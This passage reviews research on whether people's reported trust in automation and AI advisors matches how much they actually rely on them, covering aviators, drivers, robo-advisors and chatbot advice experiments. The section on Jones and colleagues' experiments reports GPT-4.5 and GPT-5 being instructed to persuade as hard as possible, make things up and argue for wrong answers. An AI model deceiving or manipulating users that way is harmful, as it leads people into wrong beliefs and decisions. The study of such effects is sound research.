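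Still, the finding suggests that a change in a system's accuracy can be easier to detect in ratings than in behavior. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, ratings were also generally more sensitive than reliance to the advisor's quality.

Patton also cites three studies whose statistical analyses suggested that accuracy affects reliance partly through trust. This is plausible, but the experimenters controlled the system's accuracy, not the participants' trust. The same statistical pattern would appear if noticing fewer errors led people both to report more trust and to follow more advice, without their trust affecting their reliance.

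### Explanations and the "trust reliance paradox"

The difference between the two measures has caused confusion in research on explainable AI (XAI), systems that show users the reasons for their output. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) compare two experiments in which researchers said they were measuring trust. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan defined trust as the percentage of AI predictions that people followed, and found that explanations increased it. Hao-Fei Cheng and others used a questionnaire, and found that explaining an admissions algorithm did not affect trust.

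The two experiments seem to conflict if both measured trust. But if the first measured reliance, explanations may have changed what people did without changing their opinion of the system. The results could also differ because the tasks did, since one experiment was about fake hotel reviews and the other about university admissions.

In a position paper with no new experiment, Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and others as evidence that trust and reliance can diverge. Participants in that study rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Zana Buçinca and colleagues had already warned of a related problem in the title of a 2020 paper, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*.

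Love and colleagues describe two more cases. Douglas Wiegmann and colleagues found that people's estimates of a decision aid's accuracy did not match how they used it, and questioned whether self-reported trust and trusting behavior reflect the same thing. Schmitt and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice comprehension questions with help from a chatbot. Reported trust differed so much from behavior that they called the result a "trust reliance paradox".

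Relying on AI while reporting low trust in it is a paradox only if trust is supposed to determine reliance, and Lee and See had denied this. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), for example, students criticized AI's mathematical ability but used it at night when nobody else could help. Trust and reliance can still be strongly correlated in such cases, because the people who think most highly of AI may also rely on it most.

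### Army aviators and drivers

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four trials of about five minutes, an aviator did four simulated tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications. The aviators could switch on automation for any of the tasks whenever they liked, and a prompt suggested it when their performance dropped.

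The aviators rated their general readiness to trust machines before the first trial and filled in the Jian checklist after every trial. Those who reported more readiness gave higher checklist ratings. But neither questionnaire predicted how long they kept the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they switched it on when prompted.

Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behavior, but the experiment was too small to show how wide the gap is. Its result is compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, and a researcher needs about 350 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. Repeated trials give more information about each aviator without adding aviators to compare.

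The aviators also used the automation about equally often whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. They may not have noticed the difference while doing four tasks at once for five minutes. If they didn't, they had little reason to adjust their trust or reliance.

Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, used drivers' hand position as a behavioral measure of trust. In a driving simulator, 25 people went through eight near-collisions while the car drove itself. The researchers coded hand position from 1.5 seconds before each collision alert to half a second after it, on a scale from 1 (both hands at rest) to 5 (at least one hand at the top of the wheel). They took a higher position as a sign of less trust because an earlier study had found that less trusting drivers held the wheel higher.

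The car behaved identically for everyone, but the researchers told one group to keep their hands on the wheel and a foot over the brakes. They told the other group that the car would do all the driving but might ask them to take over.

| Measure | Told to keep hands on the wheel | Told the car would do the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Average hand position (higher means less trust) | 3.60 | 2.45 |
| Trust rating, Jian checklist | 3.56 | 3.70 |
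| Trust rating, scale by Eric Chancey and others | 6.88 | 8.53 |

Only the difference in hand position was significant. Petkac and colleagues conclude that behavior can reveal aspects of trust that questionnaires miss. But people told to keep their hands on the wheel will presumably do so whatever they think of the car, so the instructions alone could have produced the difference. The researchers list compliance with instructions as a limitation, and it is a serious one. The similar ratings may also have been accurate, since both groups had watched the same car handle the same hazards.

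Correlations within each group are more informative because everyone in a group had the same instructions. All but one were nonsignificant. The exception was a correlation of −0.65 in the second group, where drivers who reported less distrust held the wheel higher, the opposite of what was expected. With so few drivers and several tests, this result could easily be due to chance.

### Studies that found a stronger link

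The robo-advisor experiment by Tausch and colleagues is much larger, with 520 participants. On average, they entrusted the robo-advisor with about €55,000 of an imaginary €100,000 inheritance. The paper's subtitle raises the possibility that formal verification is irrelevant for trust "yet decisive for investment behavior". The median investment was €65,000 with the mathematical proof and €50,000 with no assurance. But investments varied so widely that this difference could have been due to chance, so it is weak evidence that behavior and trust diverged.

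Across participants, however, people who reported more trust invested more, with a correlation of 0.46. Of two people picked at random, the one who reports more trust will invest more about 65% of the time. Reported mistrust was more weakly related to investment, with a correlation of −0.14.

Several features of the experiment probably strengthened the link. Participants chose the sum just before they rated their trust, so someone who had invested €80,000 may have given a high rating to be consistent. The investment was also imaginary, so it was closer to a statement of intent than to actual reliance. People who saw the investments as risky both trusted the advisor less and invested less. Adjusting for perceived risk using the published correlations reduces the correlation from 0.46 to about 0.38, which is still far above Patton and Wickens' average.

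Love and colleagues also cite a strong relationship between self-reports and behavior in research by Yu and colleagues on detecting manufacturing faults, but do not give its size. In studies of this kind, participants typically learn how well both they and the machine perform. This feedback could strengthen the relationship, because people can base both their trust rating and their next decision on it.

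Trust can also correlate highly with "use" when both are measured by questionnaire. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.44 between trust and how often people said they used generative AI. People who like the technology may overestimate how often they use it, and frequency of use doesn't show whether they accept its answers. This result therefore doesn't contradict the weaker correlations between trust and observed behavior.

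### Measurement error

Unreliable measures weaken observed correlations, so the true correlation is probably higher than 0.15. Researchers can estimate it by using the standard formula for this effect in reverse. Suppose the reliability is 0.90 for the questionnaire and 0.60 for the behavioral score:

0.15 / √(0.90 × 0.60) = 0.20

The correction raises the variance explained from about 2% to 4%. If the behavioral score's reliability were only 0.30, the corrected correlation would be 0.29. A true correlation of 0.6 would require a reliability of about 0.07, which would make the score almost pure noise.

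The questionnaires are rarely the main source of this noise. The trust scale in the robo-advisor study had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92, and Petkac and colleagues cite values of 0.94 and 0.97 for theirs. Behavioral scores can be much noisier when each person makes few decisions. Suppose people's long-run rates of following advice average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A score based on 10 decisions then has a reliability of about 0.50, and one based on 30 decisions about 0.75.

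Measurement error therefore explains some of the weakness of the correlation between reported trust and reliance, especially in short experiments. But under realistic assumptions, correcting for it would not make Patton and Wickens' average correlation strong. Researchers can check for measurement error in their own data by scoring odd- and even-numbered trials separately and seeing how well the two scores agree.

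### General questions and particular decisions

A person's overall opinion of a system may have little to do with whether they rely on it for a particular decision. A driver might rate her navigation app highly but ignore its directions on a road she knows well, so her rating and her behavior would differ even if both were measured accurately.

In the Army experiment, the aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials but communications in only 25. The checklist gave one score for the automation after each trial, so it can't account for differences between tasks within that trial. An aviator might have trusted the automation with one task and not another, or might have wanted more help with one. Separate ratings for the four tasks would have helped distinguish these explanations.

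The choice of questionnaire also matters. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* that the two scales later used in the hand-position study measure different things. A pooled average like Patton's can therefore combine correlations between reliance and different attitudes. Within a single study, some parts of trust can predict reliance when others don't. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with conversational AI, only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance.

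Reported trust should correlate more strongly with reliance when the question is about the specific decision. For example, a researcher could ask before each decision how likely the system is to be right about that case. But if the question is close to "Will you follow this advice?", a strong correlation mainly shows that people can predict their next action, and the researcher learns little about their general trust in the system.

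### Too little variation

If everyone in an experiment uses the same system, their trust ratings may be too similar to predict much about their reliance. Suppose trust and reliance have a correlation of 0.5 among people with a wide range of trust. If trust varies only half as much among the participants in one study, the expected correlation falls to about 0.28. For it to fall to 0.15, trust would have to vary only about a quarter as much as in the wider group.

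This may have happened in some of the experiments that Patton reviewed, but people who use the same kind of system don't always report similar trust. The robo-advisor study had one of the higher correlations even though the different assurances barely affected trust. Its ratings varied a fair amount, with a standard deviation of 0.87 on a 5-point scale. The Army aviators' checklist totals also varied considerably.

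Behavior can also vary too little to test whether trust matters, as when people nearly always accept help or nearly always refuse it. The aviators handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials, so there were few refusals for any questionnaire to predict.

An obvious remedy is to include systems of different quality, but mixing good and bad systems in one analysis creates a different problem.

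### Differences between groups and between people

Average trust and average reliance can both be higher for one system than for another, even if people who trust a given system more don't rely on it more. In this invented example, four people use a system that is right 60% of the time and four use one that is right 90% of the time.

| Person | System's accuracy | Trust rating (1–7) | Advice followed |
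|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2 | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 4 | 30% |
| 4 | 60% | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 90% | 5 | 60% |
| 6 | 90% | 5 | 80% |
| 7 | 90% | 7 | 60% |
| 8 | 90% | 7 | 80% |

With the better system, average trust rises from 3 to 6 and average reliance from 40% to 70%. Across all eight people, the correlation between trust and reliance is 0.69. But within each group the correlation is zero, so the ratings help predict reliance only because they help indicate which system a person used. Among users of the better system, for example, those who answered 5 and those who answered 7 both followed an average of 70% of the advice.

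Both results are correct. A company choosing between the two systems could learn from the ratings that people will probably rely more on the second, but a manager could not learn from them which users of the second system rely on it most.

This explains how Patton and Wickens could find a correlation of only 0.15 across people while trust and reliance both rose with accuracy, so the weak correlation need not be an error. A system's record could affect everyone's trust and reliance, while the remaining differences between people's ratings come from things unrelated to reliance, such as how they use a 7-point scale.

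In an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked facts with the help of an AI system. Across all participants, those who reported more trust tended to follow the AI's recommendations more (a correlation of 0.425). But within each of the three groups, which received different explanations or none, those who reported more trust tended to follow the recommendations less (correlations of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35).

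Differences between the groups' averages could produce this reversal, but if group membership accounted for similar shares of the variance in trust and in reliance, each share would have to be more than half. That would be an unusually large effect for a change in explanations, so the reversal could also come from a mistake in scoring or reporting. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) isn't independent confirmation because it repeats the same figures, though it calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance" instead of trust.

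Researchers can also compare the same person at different times to see whether she relies on a system less when her trust rating drops after an error. Comparisons between groups or between people cannot show this. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of AI decision support, found that drops in reported trust did not consistently lead to matching changes in reliance. It also found that few studies had measured behavior after a system's performance got worse.

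To separate these relationships, a researcher could measure people's trust and reliance repeatedly with several systems. She could then calculate how average trust and reliance differ between systems, how people's usual levels differ within each system, and how each person departs from their own usual levels. A single correlation over all the observations mixes these three kinds of variation.

### Using one measure in place of the other

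Even with a correlation as high as the one in the robo-advisor study, we can't reliably predict how much a particular person will rely on a system from their trust rating. Nor can we infer their trust from how much they rely on it. A hospital therefore has to look at which of an AI system's suggestions its doctors accept to find out who accepts too many, and should ask the doctors themselves to find out who distrusts the system.

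According to Patton, if greater accuracy makes people rely on a system more, a researcher comparing systems can assume that trust has risen too, but can't say by how much. This is reasonable when only accuracy changes, but it would be a mistake after a change in instructions, as the hand-position study illustrates. Inferring reliance from trust is less safe because trust ratings seem to respond more strongly than reliance does. Dzindolet's participants rated decision aids differently but relied on them equally, so a redesign that raises trust scores may leave behavior unchanged.

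Trust can affect reliance even when the correlation between them is weak. Lee and Moray proposed that operators use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Suppose two operators follow this rule. The first rates her trust 8 out of 10 and her self-confidence 9, so she works manually. The second rates his trust 5 and his self-confidence 4, so he uses the automation even though he trusts it less than she does. Trust still affects both choices, because the first would switch the automation on if her trust rose to 10, and the second would switch it off if his fell to 3.

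The correlation also measures how much people rely on AI, not whether they follow the right advice. Trust may be worth measuring even when it has no effect on reliance. Patton gives the example of an operator who distrusts a system but has too much work to manage without it. She uses it as much as a colleague who trusts it would, but she may be under more stress, and the time she spends checking it can hurt her other work.

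## What besides trust changes reliance

People may use a system they distrust, so researchers can attribute a difference in reliance to trust only if they have measured the other influences on reliance or held them constant. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this. For example, if an experimenter adds long explanations to one of two otherwise identical systems and people follow that system's advice more often, they may trust it more or may be tired of reading.

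Patton cites a review by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, who proposed that trust and reliance are less closely related when people can't judge how much the automation helps them or have little choice about using it. A behavioral score is therefore better evidence of trust when people know roughly how well they would do alone and can easily refuse the help.

### Confidence in oneself

Lee and Moray proposed that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, which explains how equal trust can lead to opposite behavior. Suppose two pharmacists use the same software to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and each rates her trust in it 7 out of 10. The first has 20 years of experience and rates her confidence in her own judgment 9, so she keeps her answer when the software disagrees. The second qualified last month and rates her self-confidence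 4, so she switches to the software's answer. A researcher who counted changed answers would wrongly conclude that the second pharmacist trusts the software far more.

Ji Gao and John Lee later expressed the idea as a formula, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe. A person's preference for automation is her trust minus her self-confidence, and it changes gradually with experience. Leaving out random variation:

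new preference = (1 − s) × old preference + s × (automation's perceived capability − own perceived capability)

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly she adjusts. Suppose s is 0.25 and her preference for automation is 2. After a fault, she thinks the automation is 2 points less capable than she is. Her preference falls to 1, then to 0.25, then to −0.31, so she switches to manual control only after the third update. Until then, she keeps using the automation even though she thinks she is more capable.

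The early evidence for the idea was strong. For his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) tracked operators of a simulated pasteurization plant over many trials. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. This is far more than the 2% that trust ratings explain on average across experiments, but the figures aren't comparable, because Lee followed the same operators over time and some of the explained variance came from their biases. In a later experiment, these biases matched operators' general attitudes toward automation.

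Self-confidence also matters when people take advice from AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which 27 people had initially disagreed with an AI system, and found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. For someone with an even chance of switching, one more point would reduce the chance to about 37%. The analysis adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right, so the more confident participants weren't just resisting bad advice.

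Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip and let them request an AI-written plan. People requested one more often when they had more confidence in the AI and less often when they had more confidence in themselves. The two effects were nearly equal in size, as would be expected if people based the decision on the difference between the two confidence levels.

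But reliance can also change confidence. In a second experiment, with 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose who received the AI's plan. Receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. If researchers ask about trust only after the task, they may find a link between trust and reliance partly because using the system made people trust it more.

### Three experiments on choosing automation

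Patton tested Lee and Moray's idea in three experiments in which people could switch automation on or off. For the first, a warehouse simulation, she recruited 155 students, though her statistical tests imply that she analyzed data from 143. The students had to dispatch each truck within three seconds of it becoming full, while also matching package codes made of letters. They could use an alert that signaled when to dispatch and was right about 86% of the time. After trying the task with and without the alert, they chose whether to use it, once with easy codes and once with codes that were hard to tell apart.

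Students who never used the alert trusted it less than the others did, but those who used it once reported about as much trust as those who used it both times. Self-confidence tracked use of the alert more closely. It was highest among students who never used the alert, lower among those who used it once, and lowest among those who used it both times. Patton asked about trust and self-confidence after each choice to keep the questions from influencing it. This order could have affected the answers, since someone who has just turned down help may want to seem capable.

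Students who first did the task manually used the alert more than those who started with it, although the average difference between self-confidence and trust was almost the same in both groups. Patton suggests that working without the alert first made its benefit more obvious. If so, training can change reliance without changing either attitude.

In the second experiment, 50 people tried to find the one hostile ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20 moving ships. An aid highlighted suspicious ships, which raised accuracy from 26% to 43%. Use of the aid had a correlation of 0.25 with trust and 0.27 with trust minus self-confidence. Neither correlation was statistically significant, so the experiment supports the idea less strongly than Patton's discussion suggests. People who did badly without the aid were no more likely to use it (r = 0.007).

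The third experiment used the same task to test whether perceived difficulty matters. Patton had some people start with 2 ships and others with 28, expecting 15 ships to seem harder after 2 than after 28. But the 86 participants she analyzed rated 15 ships about equally difficult either way, so the experiment couldn't test her question. Comparing the numbers of ships was more informative:

| Number of ships | Rated difficulty (1–5) | Trust minus self-confidence | Use of the aid |
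|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.37 | −0.11 | 45% |
| 15 | 4.06 | 0.97 | 78% |
| 28 | 4.29 | 1.18 | 83% |

On average, people used the aid more when their trust in it was higher relative to their self-confidence. Across all choices, use correlated at 0.12 with trust, −0.28 with self-confidence and 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence. This difference explained about 10% of the variance in use, only slightly more than self-confidence alone, perhaps partly because subtracting one noisy rating from another produces an even noisier score. Patton also asked people directly whether the automation was better than they were, but their answers predicted use less well (r = 0.24).

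These results support measuring self-confidence alongside trust, at least when people choose whether to switch automation on. They may not apply to automation that is always on. Patton cites an experiment by Rebecca Wiczorek and Joachim Meyer in which trust, but not self-confidence, affected whether people followed an aid.

### Too busy to check

Workload can change how much people rely on an AI system even when they trust it equally. Suppose a caseworker has to decide 60 benefit claims today with help from an AI system that she expects to be wrong on one claim in five. Checking a recommendation takes 15 minutes, so checking all 60 would take 15 hours, and she accepts most of them unchecked. A colleague with the same doubts but only 20 claims can check every recommendation in five hours, so their acceptance rates would differ.

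Most of the studies Patton cites found that people rely more on automation when their work gets harder, but two found the opposite. In an experiment by Chien and colleagues, people with a heavier workload reported more trust and obeyed more alerts, but they accepted an "all clear" most often when the workload was light. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, workload affected neither trust nor reliance.

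Patton's own experiments suggest that reliance depends on which task gets harder. In the warehouse, harder package codes reduced accuracy on both tasks, but the share of students using the alert differed by only five percentage points between the easy and hard versions, which could easily be chance. The alert couldn't match codes for them, and their confidence in dispatching trucks hardly changed. In the ship task, the aid helped with the part that became harder, and people used it more with 15 ships than with 2. The ship evidence isn't entirely consistent, though, because in the second experiment use rose from 52% with 5 ships to 63% with 20, but the difference across all four levels was not significant.

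The aid also became less accurate as the number of ships increased in that experiment, highlighting the hostile ship 89% of the time with 5 ships and 62% with 20. People still used it more when there were more ships, and their need for more help explains this more simply than greater trust does. A researcher who took use as a measure of trust would have concluded that people trusted the aid more when it was less accurate.

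Using automation takes effort too. Patton cites research in which people tended to pick one level of automation and stay with it. Patton also cites a study in which people with seven hours of training changed levels more often than beginners did. A beginner who leaves a system on after it makes an error may still trust it or find changing the setting too much trouble.

### Answering before or after seeing the advice

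The order of events in an experiment can also change reliance. In a one-step workflow, people see the AI's answer from the start. In a two-step workflow, such as the judge-advisor design, they give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Some researchers recommend the two-step workflow to reduce overreliance, because it makes people think for themselves before the AI can influence them.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two workflows with and without explanations. The analysis covered 298 people who imagined working in a university's support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave the wrong answer for four of the students. In the groups with explanations, it also listed the three facts about the student that best supported its prediction. Everyone then rated their trust on a five-point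 scale.

| Average reported trust | AI's answer shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| With explanations | 3.09 | 3.34 |

The workflow had no overall effect on reported trust, but it changed the effect of explanations. Explanations were associated with higher trust when people answered before seeing the AI's answer, and with slightly lower trust when they saw it immediately. This may be because people who had already studied a case could recognize their own reasoning in the explanation.

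Overreliance, by contrast, was higher among people who answered first, whether or not they saw explanations. Their odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high, which would raise a 50% acceptance rate to about 61%. They also agreed with the AI slightly more overall, though this difference just missed statistical significance. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer 35% of the time. The one-step groups gave no first answers, so they have no switch rate to compare.

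Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had put time into a first answer were more open to the AI's suggestion afterward. But they counted any agreement with wrong advice as overreliance. Some people may have made the same mistake before seeing the advice, then kept their answer with more confidence because the AI agreed. The published results don't separate these cases from switches to a wrong answer. The finding also depends on only four wrong predictions, the same for everyone.

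Earlier studies mostly favored having people answer before seeing the AI's advice. Spillner and colleagues cite one in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they had to answer first. In another, by Zana Buçinca and others, answering first reduced overreliance more than explanations did, and also lowered reported trust. The workflow's effect on overreliance probably depends on the task, so researchers can't assume it will be small or go in a particular direction.

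People may rely less on an AI when they answer before seeing its advice, partly because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. If a participant values a house at $300,000 and then sees the AI's estimate of $400,000, she may adjust upward from her own number and stop at $330,000. Someone with the same opinion of the AI who saw its estimate first would start from $400,000 and might end at $380,000. Participants who answer first may also rely less on the AI because they dislike admitting that their first estimate was poor.

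A two-step experiment may therefore understate reliance in ordinary use, where people often ask a chatbot before forming an answer. In the event-planning experiment, participants could request the AI's plan before writing anything. When they did, 53% of their final plans were more than 80% similar to it by Colombatto and colleagues' measure. Only 5% of the plans written without the AI's advice were that similar, so the overlap didn't come just from planning the same event.

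Experimenters can test whether asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's advice affects reliance by having some skip that step and comparing how often the two groups' final answers match the AI's. A third group without advice would show how often people reach the AI's answer on their own.

### Rewards and the cost of checking

People also have less reason to check an answer when an error would cost them little. Suppose checking always reveals the right answer. If p is the chance that the AI is right, V is the reward for a right answer and C is the cost of checking, then checking pays only if

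(1 − p) × V > C

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the reward for a correct answer is $1, checking is worth an average of 10 cents. A participant who values the time it takes at 25 cents should accept the answer unchecked. With a reward of $5, checking is worth 50 cents, so she should check. She would then reject wrong answers she would otherwise have accepted, although she still expects the AI to be right 90% of the time. Making checks quicker could have the same effect as raising the reward.

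A payment rule can change how much people rely on a system without changing their opinion of it much. The more lenient bonus rule in one of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies had this effect, though the study didn't vary how much effort checking took.

Offering a reward doesn't always encourage people to check an AI's work. Colombatto and colleagues offered $10 for the most complete plan for each event, but had secretly removed an important step from the AI's version. Of the plans by people who requested the AI's version, 15% included that step, compared with 30% of the plans by people who didn't. But plans written with the AI's help covered about twice as many of the steps in a reference answer as plans written without it, so borrowing from the AI's long plan was a sensible way to compete for the bonus, even if it meant missing something. Because everyone was offered the same bonus, the experiment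 can't show whether a larger one would have made people more careful.

Spillner and colleagues paid every participant £3 regardless of their answers, so nobody had a financial reason to spend longer on a difficult case. Wrong predictions also didn't affect any real students. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with higher stakes.

### When the cause of reliance matters

Researchers who favor behavioral measures can accept that reliance depends on more than trust, because a hospital that wants to predict harm to patients needs to know how often doctors follow bad advice, whatever their reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites several studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. A record of behavior counts these cases, which a trust questionnaire could miss.

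A measured rate of reliance may not hold when circumstances change. Suppose doctors in a trial with a light caseload accept only 10% of an AI's wrong suggestions because they have time to check its work. If the hospital then doubles their caseload, they may accept far more, even if their trust hasn't changed.

The cause matters even more when the hospital wants to reduce overreliance. Doctors in two departments might accept the same share of wrong suggestions for different reasons, so a remedy that works in one could fail in the other.

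| Why doctors accept wrong advice | What would point to this cause | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| They overestimate the AI | They expect fewer errors than it makes | Showing them where it fails |
| They underestimate themselves | They have low self-confidence but do well without advice | Showing them their own results |
| They have too little time | They accept less wrong advice on quiet days | Fewer cases per doctor |
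| Checking takes too much effort | They accept less wrong advice when the evidence is easy to open | Putting the evidence beside the suggestion |

A warning that the AI makes mistakes could help doctors who overestimate it. Overworked doctors may already know about the mistakes, and the warning would give them one more thing to read.

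## Which measures reveal overreliance on conversational AI

A chatbot user may accept wrong advice because she is busy, unsure of herself, or persuaded by the chatbot's arguments. To measure how often this happens, a researcher needs to know what the user thought beforehand, whether the chatbot was right, and what the user did afterward. Of four recent research projects on chatbot advice, only one had all three pieces of information.

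### Five conversations with a good or bad assistant

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people learn how much to rely on an assistant. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Students in a trial run got only 47% of the questions right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered them again.

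The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. They covered questions the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. A "helpful" assistant argued for the right answer every time, a "mixed" one half the time and an "unhelpful" one never. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, or GPT-5 in the last experiment, instructed to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to make things up. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's first answer, so anyone who ended up agreeing with it had changed their answer.

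The table shows how often participants switched in the fifth conversation. "Feedback" means that they learned the right answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Confidence in first answer | Advisor right in fifth conversation | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | Half the time | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | Half the time | 90% | 88% | 89% |
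| 3 | Yes | 95% | Never | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | Never | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI advisor | Yes | 90% | Half the time | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | Yes | 90% | Half the time | 51% | 45% | – |

The 61% of students who switched answers in Experiment 1 overstates the unhelpful assistant's influence. The 123 students were discussing a question they had been very unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Their estimate assumes that someone with no confidence in an answer would switch half the time and someone who was certain never would. The share who switched was therefore about 20 percentage points higher than expected by chance, even though the students had just seen the assistant get four questions wrong.

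In Experiment 2, 128 students had the same conversations without feedback, and the assistant's record made no difference. But the researchers ran the two experiments at different times, so the students may have differed in other ways. Experiment 3 removed this problem by assigning feedback at random.

### Overreliance with and without feedback

Experiment 3 is also the best test of overreliance. The fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was overreliance. Only about 3% of students would have switched by chance.

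Students who received feedback followed the helpful assistant far more often than the unhelpful one (67% against 21%). Without feedback, students followed the unhelpful one slightly more often (48% against 38%), but this difference was not significant. With about 50 students in each group, the result without feedback is compatible with anything from a 10-point advantage for the helpful assistant to a 30-point advantage for the unhelpful one. That range excludes the 46-point advantage the helpful assistant had with feedback.

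Feedback did not reduce overreliance overall. Averaged over the two assistants, students accepted the wrong answer 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without it. Feedback made them more willing to follow the assistant with the good record and less willing to follow the one with the bad record. This would help in ordinary use, where an assistant with a good record is usually right, but it couldn't help in the experiment because even the assistant with the good record was wrong on the last question.

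This makes the 67% hard to judge. Measured by outcome, every switch was overreliance, and the students' relative self-reliance (RSR) was only 0.33. But switching was arguably sensible, because students with the helpful assistant had just learned that it was right on all four questions, including two that they had confidently got wrong. Their confidence was also a poor guide, since 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence in these experiments were wrong. The 21% who followed the unhelpful assistant had no such justification, because when an advisor is always wrong on questions with two options, the right answer is the one it doesn't recommend.

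Jones and colleagues point out that chatbot users rarely get prompt, clear feedback. Someone who takes career advice may wait months to see the result, and then not know whether the advice or the job market caused it. An experiment with immediate feedback probably overstates how well people would spot a bad assistant at home. Without feedback, students also had little reason to start out cautious and become more trusting. In Experiment 4, participants followed the AI advisor in 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with them, before it had any track record.

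The percentages are not estimates for everyday chatbots, which are rarely instructed to mislead. Participants also earned nothing for right answers, so they had little reason to resist a persistent advisor.

### What ratings caught and what they missed

After the last conversation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how often the advisor had been wrong and how likely they would be to follow it in a real situation. In Experiment 2, students switched about equally often regardless of the assistant's record, but they rated the helpful assistant 3.0 for how often it was wrong and the unhelpful one 4.0. A company that looked only at how often users accepted its chatbot's answers would have seen no difference between a system that was always right and one that was always wrong.

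The ratings were not very sensitive, though. The mixed assistant also scored 4.0, so students didn't distinguish an assistant that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong. The differences in how likely they were to follow the advice in a real situation were not significant. In Experiment 3, students without feedback rated the unhelpful assistant as more deceptive and less persuasive than the helpful one, but their estimates of how often it was wrong did not reflect its record.

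Students' behavior could also have influenced their ratings. In early disagreements without feedback, students in Experiment 3 accepted the assistant's claim 81% of the time when it was true and 48% of the time when it was false. A student who has just rejected two of the assistant's arguments may conclude that it is often wrong. In that case, her behavior in the first four conversations, but not in the fifth, contained the same information as her rating.

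Experiment 4, with US adults recruited online, compared AI advisors with human advisors, who were other participants given the same instructions to persuade. People noticed that helpful human advisors were wrong less often than mixed ones (2.8 against 4.0), but they were hardly more likely to follow them. With AI advisors, a good record raised both the rated likelihood of following the advice, from 4.0 to 5.4, and the share of people who switched.

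In Experiment 1, ratings alone would have led a researcher to underestimate overreliance. Students rated their likelihood of following the unhelpful assistant at 2.5 on average, which suggests that the feedback had put them off, but most of them had just adopted its answer. Those who adopted it may have given higher ratings than the rest, but some of them must have answered below 4, the midpoint. If they had all answered at least 4, the average would have been at least 2.8 even if everyone else had answered 1.

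The order of events may have widened the gap. Students chose their final answer after four rounds of feedback but rated the assistant after the fifth, when some had just learned that it had talked them out of a right answer. Asking for the rating before the fifth conversation would have made the comparison fairer, but it might also have made students more careful.

Only the questionnaire could show what students thought had gone wrong. They rated the chance that the unhelpful assistant had made mistakes at 5.7 and the chance that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. They considered both explanations likely and didn't clearly favor either, although the assistant was following instructions to mislead them.

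### More trust, but no difference in donations

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a large difference in trust with no matching difference in behavior. Some of their 572 participants acted as advisors. Others had a chance to win £97 in a lottery and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. Unlike in the trust games with chatbots, the advisor had no money to keep or return.

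| | AI advisor | Human advisor | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness rating (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Advisors who suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

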